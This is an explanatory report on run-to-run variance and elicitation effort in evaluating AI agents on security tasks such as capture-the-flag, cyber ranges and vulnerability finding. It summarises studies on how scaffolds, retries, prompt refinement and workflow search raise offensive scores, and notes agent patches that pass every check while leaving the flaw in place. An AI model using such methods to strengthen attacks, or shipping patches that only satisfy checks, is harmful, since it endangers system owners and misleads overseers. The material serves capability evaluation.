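# Run-to-run variance and elicitation effort in evaluating AI agents on security tasks

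## What does a score on a security task measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns each result for it to read before it writes the next command. Evaluators test agents on offensive security tasks, such as breaking into a practice system or looking for a flaw in a program, and on defensive tasks, such as repairing a flaw or working out from logs how an intruder got in. Most of these tests produce a single score, the percentage of tasks the agent solved.

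That percentage depends partly on chance and partly on how the evaluation is set up. An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical conditions, and the same model can score far higher when the evaluator gives it better tools or a larger budget.

### One run from start to finish

A *task* is one security problem with a defined starting state and a rule for deciding success. A *run* is one independent attempt at a task, from a fresh start to either success or a stopping limit. Terms vary, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial".

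*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In one task, MOTP, the agent receives a short instruction to "capture the flag" on a named server, along with the source code of the small web application that the server runs. The *flag* is a string of characters that nobody could plausibly guess. The agent's copy of the code contains a dummy flag, and only the server holds the real one, so an agent that submits the real flag has almost certainly got past the application's login.

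The agent then works in a loop. The model reads its memory, which at first holds only the instructions, and writes a response containing a command. The software executes the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the memory, and the model responds again. Zhang and colleagues kept only the instructions and the last three exchanges in memory, so the model lost anything older unless it had copied it into its notes. A run ended when the agent submitted an answer or after 15 rounds. The evaluator, here a short program, gave 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else.

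The *scaffold* is everything around the model: the prompt, the tools, the memory rule and the loop. Evaluators also limit how long the agent may run by capping the number of rounds, the time, the money or, very often, the tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A *token budget* is the cap on tokens in one run. Zhang and colleagues allowed 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per response, or at most 120,000 over 15 rounds. Two years later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 71 tasks of the same type with 50 million tokens per run. No current model can take in a run that long all at once, so the scaffold replaces the earlier parts with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

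Allowing an agent more rounds in one run is different from allowing it to start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop counts rounds within a run, during which the agent can learn from its mistakes. The outer loop counts runs, and the agent starts each one with an empty memory.

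### How evaluators check success

Security tasks are well suited to automatic scoring because a successful attack usually leaves something a program can check. Wei and colleagues give this as one reason agents can improve so readily at security tasks. What the program checks depends on the type of task.

MOTP is a *capture-the-flag (CTF) task*, which is scored by comparing the submitted string with the correct flag, but evaluators differ on the details. Zhang and colleagues accepted one submission per run. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran 39 of the Cybench challenges with three submissions per run, ignored capitalization and accepted the flag anywhere inside the answer. A wrong first guess ends the run under the older rule but leaves two more submissions under the newer one.

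In vulnerability finding, the agent gets the source code of a real program and must produce an input that makes the program crash. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 such tasks from 188 software projects. The scoring program runs the agent's input on the versions from before and after the developers' repair. The agent succeeds if the first crashes and the second does not, since an input that crashes both has probably hit some other fault. According to the prompt printed in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), the agent may try as many inputs as it likes on the vulnerable version but never sees the repaired one, and only the file it names at the end counts. An agent can therefore find a working input and still score zero because it names a different one that fails.

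A score also depends on how much information the evaluator gives the agent at the start. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes CyberGym's four levels. At level 0 the agent has only the code, at level 1 it also has a description of the bug, and at levels 2 and 3 it gets parts of the solution. A CyberGym percentage is hard to interpret without its level.

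*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) withholds the description of the flaw and adds patching to the task, so the agent must find a flaw, prove it with a crash and write a patch. It checks each run in four stages: the agent's input must crash the program; the patch must stop that crash; the project's own tests must still pass; and, as a last diagnostic, the patch must also stop the recorded crash for the flaw the task was built around. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, 24.9% of runs passed the first stage, 21.9% the second, 19.2% the third and 7.6% the fourth. Most of the last drop comes from agents that found and repaired a different flaw, which Shi and colleagues regard as a valid success. The third-stage rate therefore measures how often the agent finds and fixes any flaw, while the fourth measures how often it fixes the one the task was built around.

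A *penetration test* is an authorised attack on a network, meant to show how far an intruder could get. The natural measure of an agent's success is the number of machines it takes over. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test on commercial practice networks in which the goal was to take over every machine, and then compares the attacker's success with and without AI defenders. Live networks pose a difficulty that CTF tasks do not. Wei and colleagues point out that repeated failed logins may lock an account or alert the defenders, which the attacker cannot undo. A second attempt then starts from a different state and is not an independent run, unless the evaluator can rebuild the network.

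Evaluators can do so in a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the agent must complete a long chain of steps. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists the usual steps as mapping the network, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting one, gaining higher privileges, and moving on to the next machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step range called The Last Ones and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Its score is 30% if only finished attacks count and 69% if every step counts. The gap is wider for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished, so it scores either zero or 50%. These scores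 don't directly show how the agents would do against a company with a good security team, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Tests of defensive investigation often award points. Kassianik and colleagues gave agents the logs of a fictional company and 31 questions about two attacks on it, worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent received a hint that reduced the points a later correct answer could earn. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4%. Sol had the higher share of correct answers, 97.8% to 96.8%, but each question was run three times, so its lead was one answer out of 93.

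### One model, several scores

A score therefore describes a combination of model, scaffold, budget and scoring rule. Kassianik and colleagues call such a combination an "operating point" and decline to rank models without one. The results of Shi and colleagues show how much each part can matter. Under the three-stage rule, with a cap of $10 and 90 minutes per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10.6% of tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 5.4% in the OpenHands scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.9% under the $10 cap and 62.6% without it. GPT-5.4 solved 65.9% under the cap, but a reader who saw only the capped results would not learn that much of its lead over Opus came from the price of Opus's tokens.

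Some conditions that affect a score lie outside the evaluator's own software. Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, counting refusals as failures. The model refused in 106 of 117 runs and solved 9.4% of the challenges. In a later set of runs, after their account had passed an OpenAI verification check, it solved 87.2%. They caution that other things may have changed between the two dates, but the model and benchmark alone clearly do not determine the score.

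*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, a scaffold that guides the work, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. Elicitation can also include further training. Wei and colleagues, for example, had a model practise on tasks and then trained it on its own successful runs. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

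### Four tasks, five runs each

Suppose an evaluator has made all these choices and runs the agent five times on each of four tasks. The agent solves task A every time, B three times, C once and D never.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved | 5 of 5 |
| B | solved | failed | solved | solved | failed | 3 of 5 |
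| C | failed | failed | solved | failed | failed | 1 of 5 |
| D | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0 of 5 |
| Share solved | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | average 45% |

Behind each row is a *success probability*, the chance that this agent solves this task in one run under fixed conditions. Nobody can observe it directly. Five runs give only a rough estimate: 100% for A, 60% for B, 20% for C and 0% for D. Three common scores summarise such a table:

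- *pass@1* is the success probability averaged over the tasks, here 45%.
- *pass@k* is the share of tasks that one expects the agent to solve at least once in k runs; in these five runs it solved 75% at least once.
- *pass^k* is the share of tasks that one expects it to solve in every one of k runs; here it solved 25% every time.

The three measures are equal for a single run and diverge as the number of runs, k, grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

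An evaluator who ran each task only once would have seen one of the five columns and reported 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the column. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, a single pass would give 25% about 32 times in 100, 50% about 56 times and 75% about 12 times, but never the true average of 45%.

The evaluator changed nothing between those columns, so all the differences between them are due to chance. Elicitation, such as a better scaffold or a larger budget, changes the success probabilities themselves. It might raise task C from 20% to 60%, and no number of extra runs under the old setup would reveal that, because they only bring the estimate closer to the agent's true rate under that setup. How much any score can vary by chance under a fixed setup is therefore a separate question from how much the evaluator's choices can change it.

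Run-to-run variance and the effect of elicitation are easy to confuse. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt and sees the score rise from 50% to 75% on one pass has learned very little, because the agent in the table got both scores without any change. One remedy is to show the spread across runs, as *AgentCyberRange* (2026) does by plotting the range from the best to the worst of three runs at each budget. The paper also reports that agents were unstable from one run to the next.

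### What an error costs

Developers and governments use these scores to judge how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities, and defenders want them to help decide where to spend money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. They concluded that the AI of that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. Such a conclusion depends on how close 11 was to the most the model could have solved.

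If a score is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. If a score is too high, the developer may withhold or restrict a model without good reason, and people who would have used it for defence lose access.

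On defensive tasks, overestimating an agent is more dangerous than underestimating it, because someone may rely on the agent. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches blocked the crash at the point where the program reported it but left the underlying defect in place. Those patches passed every check and counted as successes.

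## Why do identical runs give different results, and by how much?

Two runs count as identical when the model, scaffold, budget, task and scoring rule are the same. Their results can still differ because of chance in how the software picks each token, how the provider's servers do the arithmetic behind that choice, and how commands run on the target. They can also differ because the provider changes something without notice.

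### Four sources of variation

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. Anthropic and OpenAI both use 1.0 unless the user asks for something else, according to Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*

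A long run involves thousands of random draws. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, describes two customers who each repeated a scan on unchanged code and got a different number of findings. It also shows that if a run contains L decisions, and each comes out the same way in a second run with probability at most κ, then the two runs agree on every decision with probability at most κ^L. For 500 decisions and κ = 0.99, that is less than 1%.

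The paper recommends taking decisions away from the model, for example by letting a fixed rule sort the files to scan. It argues that this helps far more than lowering the temperature, but the formula doesn't show that, since cutting either the number of decisions or the chance of a mismatch to a tenth raises the bound to about 61%. The better reason to remove decisions is that a developer can remove one completely, while no temperature setting brings the chance of a mismatch to zero.

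Rounding can make identical runs differ even at temperature 0, when the software no longer chooses tokens at random. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A provider's servers split each calculation over many processors and handle several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, list numerical precision, parallel processing, hardware-specific optimisation and batching as causes. Erdem quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says that even at temperature 0 "the results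 will not be fully deterministic".

The environment also adds variation. A command may finish just inside the time limit in one run and just outside it in the next. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, mentions time-outs, slow pages and occasional server errors. Files left over from earlier runs can also affect later ones. In Erdem's tests, a tool for attacking databases saved its results on disk and nobody cleared them, so 398 of 400 runs started with information from an earlier run. Erdem estimates that this shortened one step by 5 to 30 seconds and left the number of rounds unchanged. A leftover file containing a password would have been more serious. To separate the model's share of the variation from the environment's, an evaluator can replace the real tools with simulated ones that always behave the same way, as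 *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does.

Finally, a provider can change a model without changing its name. Erdem mentions updates to the weights, safety training and interface, none of which users can see. Providers also run short of capacity. During Erdem's runs with Claude Sonnet 4 in March 2026, Anthropic's servers answered 91 of 1,135 requests with an "overloaded" error. The scaffold didn't retry them, so 39 of the 100 runs ended early. The success rate of one attack fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, a drop that could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

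Erdem at first misread these errors as refusals, and an early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. A later check of the logs found no refusals. An audit of the scaffold's code also found that it had mistakenly never set a temperature for Claude, which therefore ran at 1.0 while the other three models ran at 0.3.

### How a small difference becomes a different attack

The probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities for every token after it. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of the same agent on a programming task at temperature 0. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched only the file that it assumed was the right one, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched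 the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint test by the cloud security company Wiz Research and the AI evaluation firm Irregular, gives a security example. In the Shark challenge, the weakness was an "uploads" folder left open on the website. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try instead of using the standard tools for finding such folders. Whenever the list lacked "uploads", the agent moved on to more sophisticated attacks and never solved the challenge.

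Agents can also give up by chance. Erdem's target did not respond to the usual check for whether a machine is on, so a first scan could show nothing there. In 8 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted that result and stopped within three rounds. It continued in the other 92, and in 85 of those it broke into all three of the machine's services.

Different paths don't always lead to different results, though. Erdem recorded the order in which each agent went through the phases of an attack and counted 98 different sequences in 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini. The 56 fully successful runs each followed a different sequence. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* cites earlier work in which inconsistent behaviour predicted failure in question-answering agents, but agents could evidently succeed in many ways on Erdem's target. To measure how much a score varies, an evaluator has to compare outcomes, because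 comparing the agents' commands would exaggerate the variation.

### 60,000 runs on programming tasks

The largest measurement here comes from programming. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check whether the fix works. They tested all 12 combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks.

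The best and worst of the ten scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation, the typical distance of one run's score from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A gain of two or three points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

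Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make scores repeatable. In all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the model's recommended setting. The widest range of scores, 60.6% to 66.6%, came from Devstral-2 at temperature 0. Ten runs are too few, however, to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent much worse. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may get a score that is too low and still varies.

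Setting the temperature to 0 delays the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median point at which two runs split moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens.

The total score varies less between runs than results on individual tasks do, because tasks gained in one run offset tasks lost. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its better scaffold, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. But Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five runs it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, which means it would solve about 37% in some runs but not others. Estimates of whether an agent can carry out one particular attack are therefore much more uncertain than its total score.

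Scores on a security evaluation with a few dozen tasks will usually vary more than this because, other things being equal, the standard deviation of a total score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If a set of 40 tasks had the same mix of easy and hard ones as the 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 5.3, and the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points would become roughly 8 to 21. Each task would be worth 2.5 points, so a difference of two tasks between runs would not be unusual.

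Two other differences make the figures an imperfect guide. The models are older and weaker than the ones evaluators now worry about, and both scaffolds kept the full history of each run, whereas long security runs depend on compaction. The summary that compaction produces can leave out a detail in one run and keep it in another. Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of this on variance to future work.

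Small security tests show large swings between runs. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measured how often an AI attacker could trick another agent in conversation, with three repeats for some models and conditions. The standard deviation of the attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with only six or ten scenarios per condition, in which case a different result on one scenario would move the score by about 17 or 10 points.

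### Repeated runs on security tasks

Erdem ran four agents 100 times each against a practice machine with three deliberately weak services: a web shop, a remote login and a file server. The prompt named the tools to use and the order of the attack, and a run could last at most 25 rounds. The table shows how many services the agents broke into.

| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
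| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 runs | 0 runs | 7 runs | 85 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 runs | 6 runs | 2 runs | 61 runs |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 runs | 6 runs | 38 runs | 56 runs |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 runs | 18 runs | 36 runs | 25 runs |

From a single run of Qwen2.5-Coder, an evaluator could have concluded with almost equal likelihood that the model was harmless or that it could take over the whole machine. It usually failed by declaring the attack finished too early, which happened in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini more often kept going, and in 23 runs it reached the 25-round limit with at least one service still unbroken. A higher limit might have turned some of those failures into successes.

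The overload errors had interrupted all 39 of Claude's incomplete runs. The other figures in the paper imply that 58 runs had no such error, and Claude broke into all three services in every one of them. Its 61% completion rate therefore mainly measures how Anthropic's servers performed over seven hours in March. When the servers worked, Claude was the most consistent of the four agents, even though it ran at the highest temperature.

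The study used only one target, and it was an easy one, so the percentages are weak evidence of how these models would do on others. Wiz Research and Irregular tested stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on a more varied set of ten web challenges. They based the challenges on real security incidents, such as an exposed database and a flaw in how a site handled logins. The agents solved nine of the ten, but they solved three of those nine in only 30% to 60% of runs. No run solved the tenth. Even if the agents always solved the other six, one run of each challenge could have given any score from six to nine out of ten.

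Wiz Research and Irregular count the three challenges with inconsistent results as solved, because a run cost about $2 and an attacker could try again. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of finding the flag at least once in five runs, and one that succeeds in 60% has a 97% chance in four. Counting these challenges as solved assumes that an attacker can retry without being noticed, which the two companies consider likely for so few attempts.

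When defenders use an agent to scan their own code and it reports nothing, the code may be sound, or the agent may have missed a flaw that it would have found on another run. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper by staff of AISLE, a company that develops AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested 50 models on 50 publicly known flaws, with ten runs of each model on each flaw. The best model in a single pass found an average of 26.7 flaws. Repeating its scans until it had at least an 80% chance of finding 45 flaws would cost $41. A mixture of cheap models would reach the same target for less than $1.

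The researchers selected those 50 flaws because models detected them inconsistently. The results therefore show how unreliable a single scan can be on difficult cases, but not how common such cases are. The repeated results also varied more than a simple coin-flip model predicts, so the paper fits a more flexible beta-binomial model.

Another AISLE study is closer to the ordinary case because it didn't select flaws in this way. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered in real software. Each model scanned the relevant files four times, both with and without a short briefing on the code. When a model found a flaw in at least one of the four scans, it missed the same flaw in at least one other scan 62% of the time. On average, a single scan found 68% of the flaws that four scans found together. Another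 language model judged whether each report described the right flaw, so inconsistent judging may explain part of the variation. Simecek and colleagues also left out the largest models, whose results might have varied less.

Some findings are much more repeatable than others. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. They compared the results with those of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, their employer. Of the 158 model findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 that the scanner did not report, only 22 appeared in all five scans and 80 appeared in just one. Some of these 161 were probably false alarms, but at least one looked like a real flaw that the scanner had missed.

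Part of that contrast may come from how Tal and colleagues counted findings. A report matched the scanner's list if it named the right type of flaw, but an additional finding counted as repeated only if it recurred in the same file and on the same line. A model that placed the same flaw on a neighbouring line in its second scan would therefore have looked inconsistent.

Some security tests find little variation. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests ten models on ten CTF challenges, with three runs of each, and describes the variance in its pilot runs as "generally low". The scoring probably reduces the variance, because the benchmark gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches. If an agent always completes the early steps but only sometimes captures the flag, its partial-credit score will be fairly steady, but its score for complete success will vary much more.

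### Which tasks vary most, and are newer models steadier?

If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 10% or 90%, and about 2% when p is 99%. Results therefore vary most on tasks the agent solves about half the time, and not at all on tasks it always solves or always fails.

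*AutoPenBench* (2024) reports ten runs per task for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with settings meant to minimise randomness. The agent solved an easy task in all ten runs, although the number of steps in the final stage varied from 1 to 11. It solved a harder task of the same type in four of ten runs.

Better models succeed more often, but whether their results are also more consistent depends on how often the old model succeeded. An improvement reduces variation on a task that the old model solved half the time, but creates it on a task that the old model never solved. As evaluators replace tasks that have become too easy with harder ones, they keep returning the set to the range of success probabilities where a single run is least informative.

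Recent models' results still vary from run to run. Claude Mythos Preview finished the cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts, and at a 30% success rate, two runs disagree 42% of the time. Outside security, *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and optimisation problems. The agent solved 18 of 32 easy problems at least once but only 7 every time. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time.

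Tal and colleagues directly compared two generations of Claude Opus, and the newer model's results varied more between runs. The standard deviation of agreement with the conventional scanner was 2.2 points for Opus 4.7 and 0.2 or 0.3 points for Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.7 ran at maximum effort and Opus 4.6 at medium or high. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 from medium to high effort increased its standard deviation from 0.9 to 3.5 points, so the effort setting may matter more than the model's age.

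In the same tests, consistent results were not always good ones. On the largest of the ten projects, Opus 4.6 at high effort scored 40% in all five scans. That was the best score of any model on that project, but every scan missed all the places on the scanner's list where an attacker could reach files outside the intended folder. More scans with the same setup would probably have missed them too.

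## How much do the scaffold and the prompt change the score?

More runs don't help an agent if its scaffold cuts off output the model needs to read or lacks a tool the task requires. Fixing such problems can change a score far more than chance usually does. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from solving 43 of 85 tasks to solving 79 after researchers rebuilt its scaffold, even though it had half as many attempts at each task.

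### How scores on InterCode-CTF rose from 40% to 95%

Those tasks belong to InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. Its developers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reached 72 out of 100 with *EnIGMA*, an agent with interactive tools. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests the offensive abilities of AI systems, reported 81 out of 85 (95%) in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

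The model, the tasks and the number of attempts also differed between the studies. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, most of which depended on websites that no longer worked. When they reran the original setup on the smaller set, GPT-4 again solved 40 tasks, but its score rose from 40% to 47%. EnIGMA's score on that set could be as high as 85%, if none of the 72 tasks it solved were dropped. The Palisade agent also had five attempts at each task, while Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts. The gap between 95% and 72% is therefore weak evidence that Palisade's simpler design was better.

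The results for GPT-4o alone are much more informative, because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

| Setup | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| Original scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| New scaffold | 5 | 79 |
| New scaffold, with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plans | 5 | 81 |

Nine extra attempts led to 17 more solved tasks, and the new scaffold led to another 36 with fewer attempts. The new scaffold also allowed 30 rounds instead of 10, but the extra rounds explain little of the gain, since the final agent still solved 77 tasks when Turtayev and colleagues limited it to 10 rounds.

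The researchers found most of the other improvements by reading logs of failed runs. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result to 500 characters, so the model lost information it had already found. The new scaffold kept the whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. Some commands had failed because programs were missing, so the researchers installed them. Other runs failed because the model wrote invalid commands or submitted flags in the wrong format. The researchers fixed many of these problems by using an OpenAI feature that forces replies into a set structure.

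Turtayev and colleagues also had the agent write down a thought before each command, a method called *ReAct*, and make a plan partway through the run. They consider ReAct their most important improvement. A more elaborate method, in which the agent tried five possible commands at each step and kept the most promising, did no better.

Programs that stay open and wait for input, such as text editors, cause problems in a simple command loop. Abramovich and colleagues built special tools for them, while Turtayev and colleagues banned them and let the model edit files with ordinary commands. Abramovich and colleagues also describe "soliloquizing", in which the model makes up a command's output instead of waiting for the real one. A scaffold can prevent this by ending the model's turn as soon as it writes a command.

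To see which changes mattered, the Palisade team removed them from the final agent one at a time. Without the fixed reply structure, it solved 73 tasks instead of 81. Removing the plan, the extra programs or the longer time limit for commands each lowered the total by three, which could easily be chance. The test probably understates all these effects because the agent still had five attempts at each task. If a change lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 40%, the chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts only falls from almost 100% to 92%.

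Some of the flags may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine tasks right, though seven of those looked easy enough to solve almost at once. Another agent submitted the flag for a different task from the one it was working on. But memorised flags would also have helped GPT-4o in the original scaffold, so they are unlikely to explain a gain of 36 tasks.

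### Five ways to improve an agent for $36

The Palisade team improved its agent by hand. Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could gain by leaving the work to the model itself, without human expertise or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and tested five methods on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, with 54 others for practice:

- *Repeated attempts:* the agent starts again from scratch until it succeeds or reaches a limit.
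- *More rounds:* each run can last longer.
- *Prompt refinement:* after a failed run, the model reads the record and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the instructions for the next run.
- *Self-training:* the researchers train the model further on 33 of its own successful runs on the practice tasks.
- *Workflow search:* the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls each round, and a program tests every version on the practice tasks.

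Eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, improved the agent's performance by more than 40% and cost less than $36. The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the tasks in one attempt, so a 40% relative gain would bring its score to about 81%.

That comparison mixes a one-attempt score, the 58%, with best results that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Readers can separate the two effects using the failure counts in the paper's appendix.

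| Method | Attempts per task | Average tasks unsolved, of 36 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 1 | 15.1 or 16.2 | 58% or 55% |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Self-training | 1 | 16.6 to 16.8 | 53% to 54% |
| Workflow search | 1 | 13.2 to 13.4 | 63% |
| Unmodified agent | 10 | 7.0 | 81% |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 | 81% |

Ten plain attempts raised the score by 39% relative to the baseline, and ten attempts with prompt refinement raised it by 40%, so almost all of the gain came from trying again. Prompt refinement mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, since five refined attempts left as many tasks unsolved as seven plain ones. Wei and colleagues are right that a one-attempt score understates what a persistent attacker could do, but their result is poor evidence that agents get much better at hacking by studying their own mistakes.

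Failures to follow the required reply format fell about as much under plain repetition, from 2.4 tasks to 0.1, as with prompt refinement, from 2.9 to 0.2. Wei and colleagues also credit refinement with teaching the agent the format, but these errors seem to be random slips that a fresh attempt usually avoids. Advice from an earlier run should help more when an agent keeps repeating the same useless command. Those failures fell from 0.9 tasks to 0.6 with refinement and from 0.9 to 0.8 without it, but the numbers are too small to show that the advice made the difference.

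Workflow search improved the one-attempt score more than any other method in the table. It eliminated format errors and reduced repeated commands from 0.9 tasks to 0.2. More runs then ran out of rounds, so the new workflow probably let agents continue in runs that would otherwise have failed earlier.

The evidence on self-training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues report that five passes over the 33 successful runs improved the model on new tasks, but in their failure counts the trained model did slightly worse than the original. After ten passes it also got stuck repeating a command twice as often. They suggest that training on a few successful runs makes the model's behaviour less varied. If so, repeated attempts would be less useful.

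More rounds helped little on harder tasks. On 200 university-level challenges from New York University, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds reduced the average number of unsolved tasks only from 194.9 to 193.2. About 59 fewer runs failed by reaching the limit, but 46 more failed because of badly formatted replies and 18 more because the record of the run had become too long for the model to read. To find out what a larger budget can achieve with this scaffold, an evaluator would first have to fix the reply format and the way it handles long records.

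### Targets that cannot be reset

How much an attacker can gain from these methods depends on whether the target can return to its starting state. Wei and colleagues call an environment *non-stateful* if the attacker can reset it or has several identical copies, and *stateful* if earlier actions leave permanent effects. A program copied onto the attacker's computer is non-stateful, while a live login page that locks accounts is stateful.

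In an environment that cannot be reset, the agent gets one attempt, so the attacker cannot use repetition or prompt refinement. The attacker can still allow more rounds or prepare the agent on practice tasks beforehand. The best of these options in the table, workflow search, raised the score from 55% to 63%. The gain of more than 40% therefore applies only to targets that the attacker can reset.

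The boundary is not fixed, because an attacker can study a live system and build a copy to practise on. Wei and colleagues include such copies in their account of how attackers could prepare. They took their practice and test tasks from the same benchmark, and did not test how well an agent performs on the real system after practising on an imperfect copy.

### Temperature and other model settings

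An evaluator can also change how the software picks each token. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) kept the scaffold the same and varied the temperature, the limit on the length of each reply, and *top-p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. They ran these tests on *CTFTiny*, a set of 50 challenges.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks at the default settings, which were temperature 1, no exclusion of unlikely tokens, and replies of up to 4,096 tokens. When unlikely tokens were excluded, it solved 32 to 34. GPT-4.1 did best at temperature 0.6, solving 21 tasks, one more than at the default. Shao and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from more randomness and the best settings differ between models.

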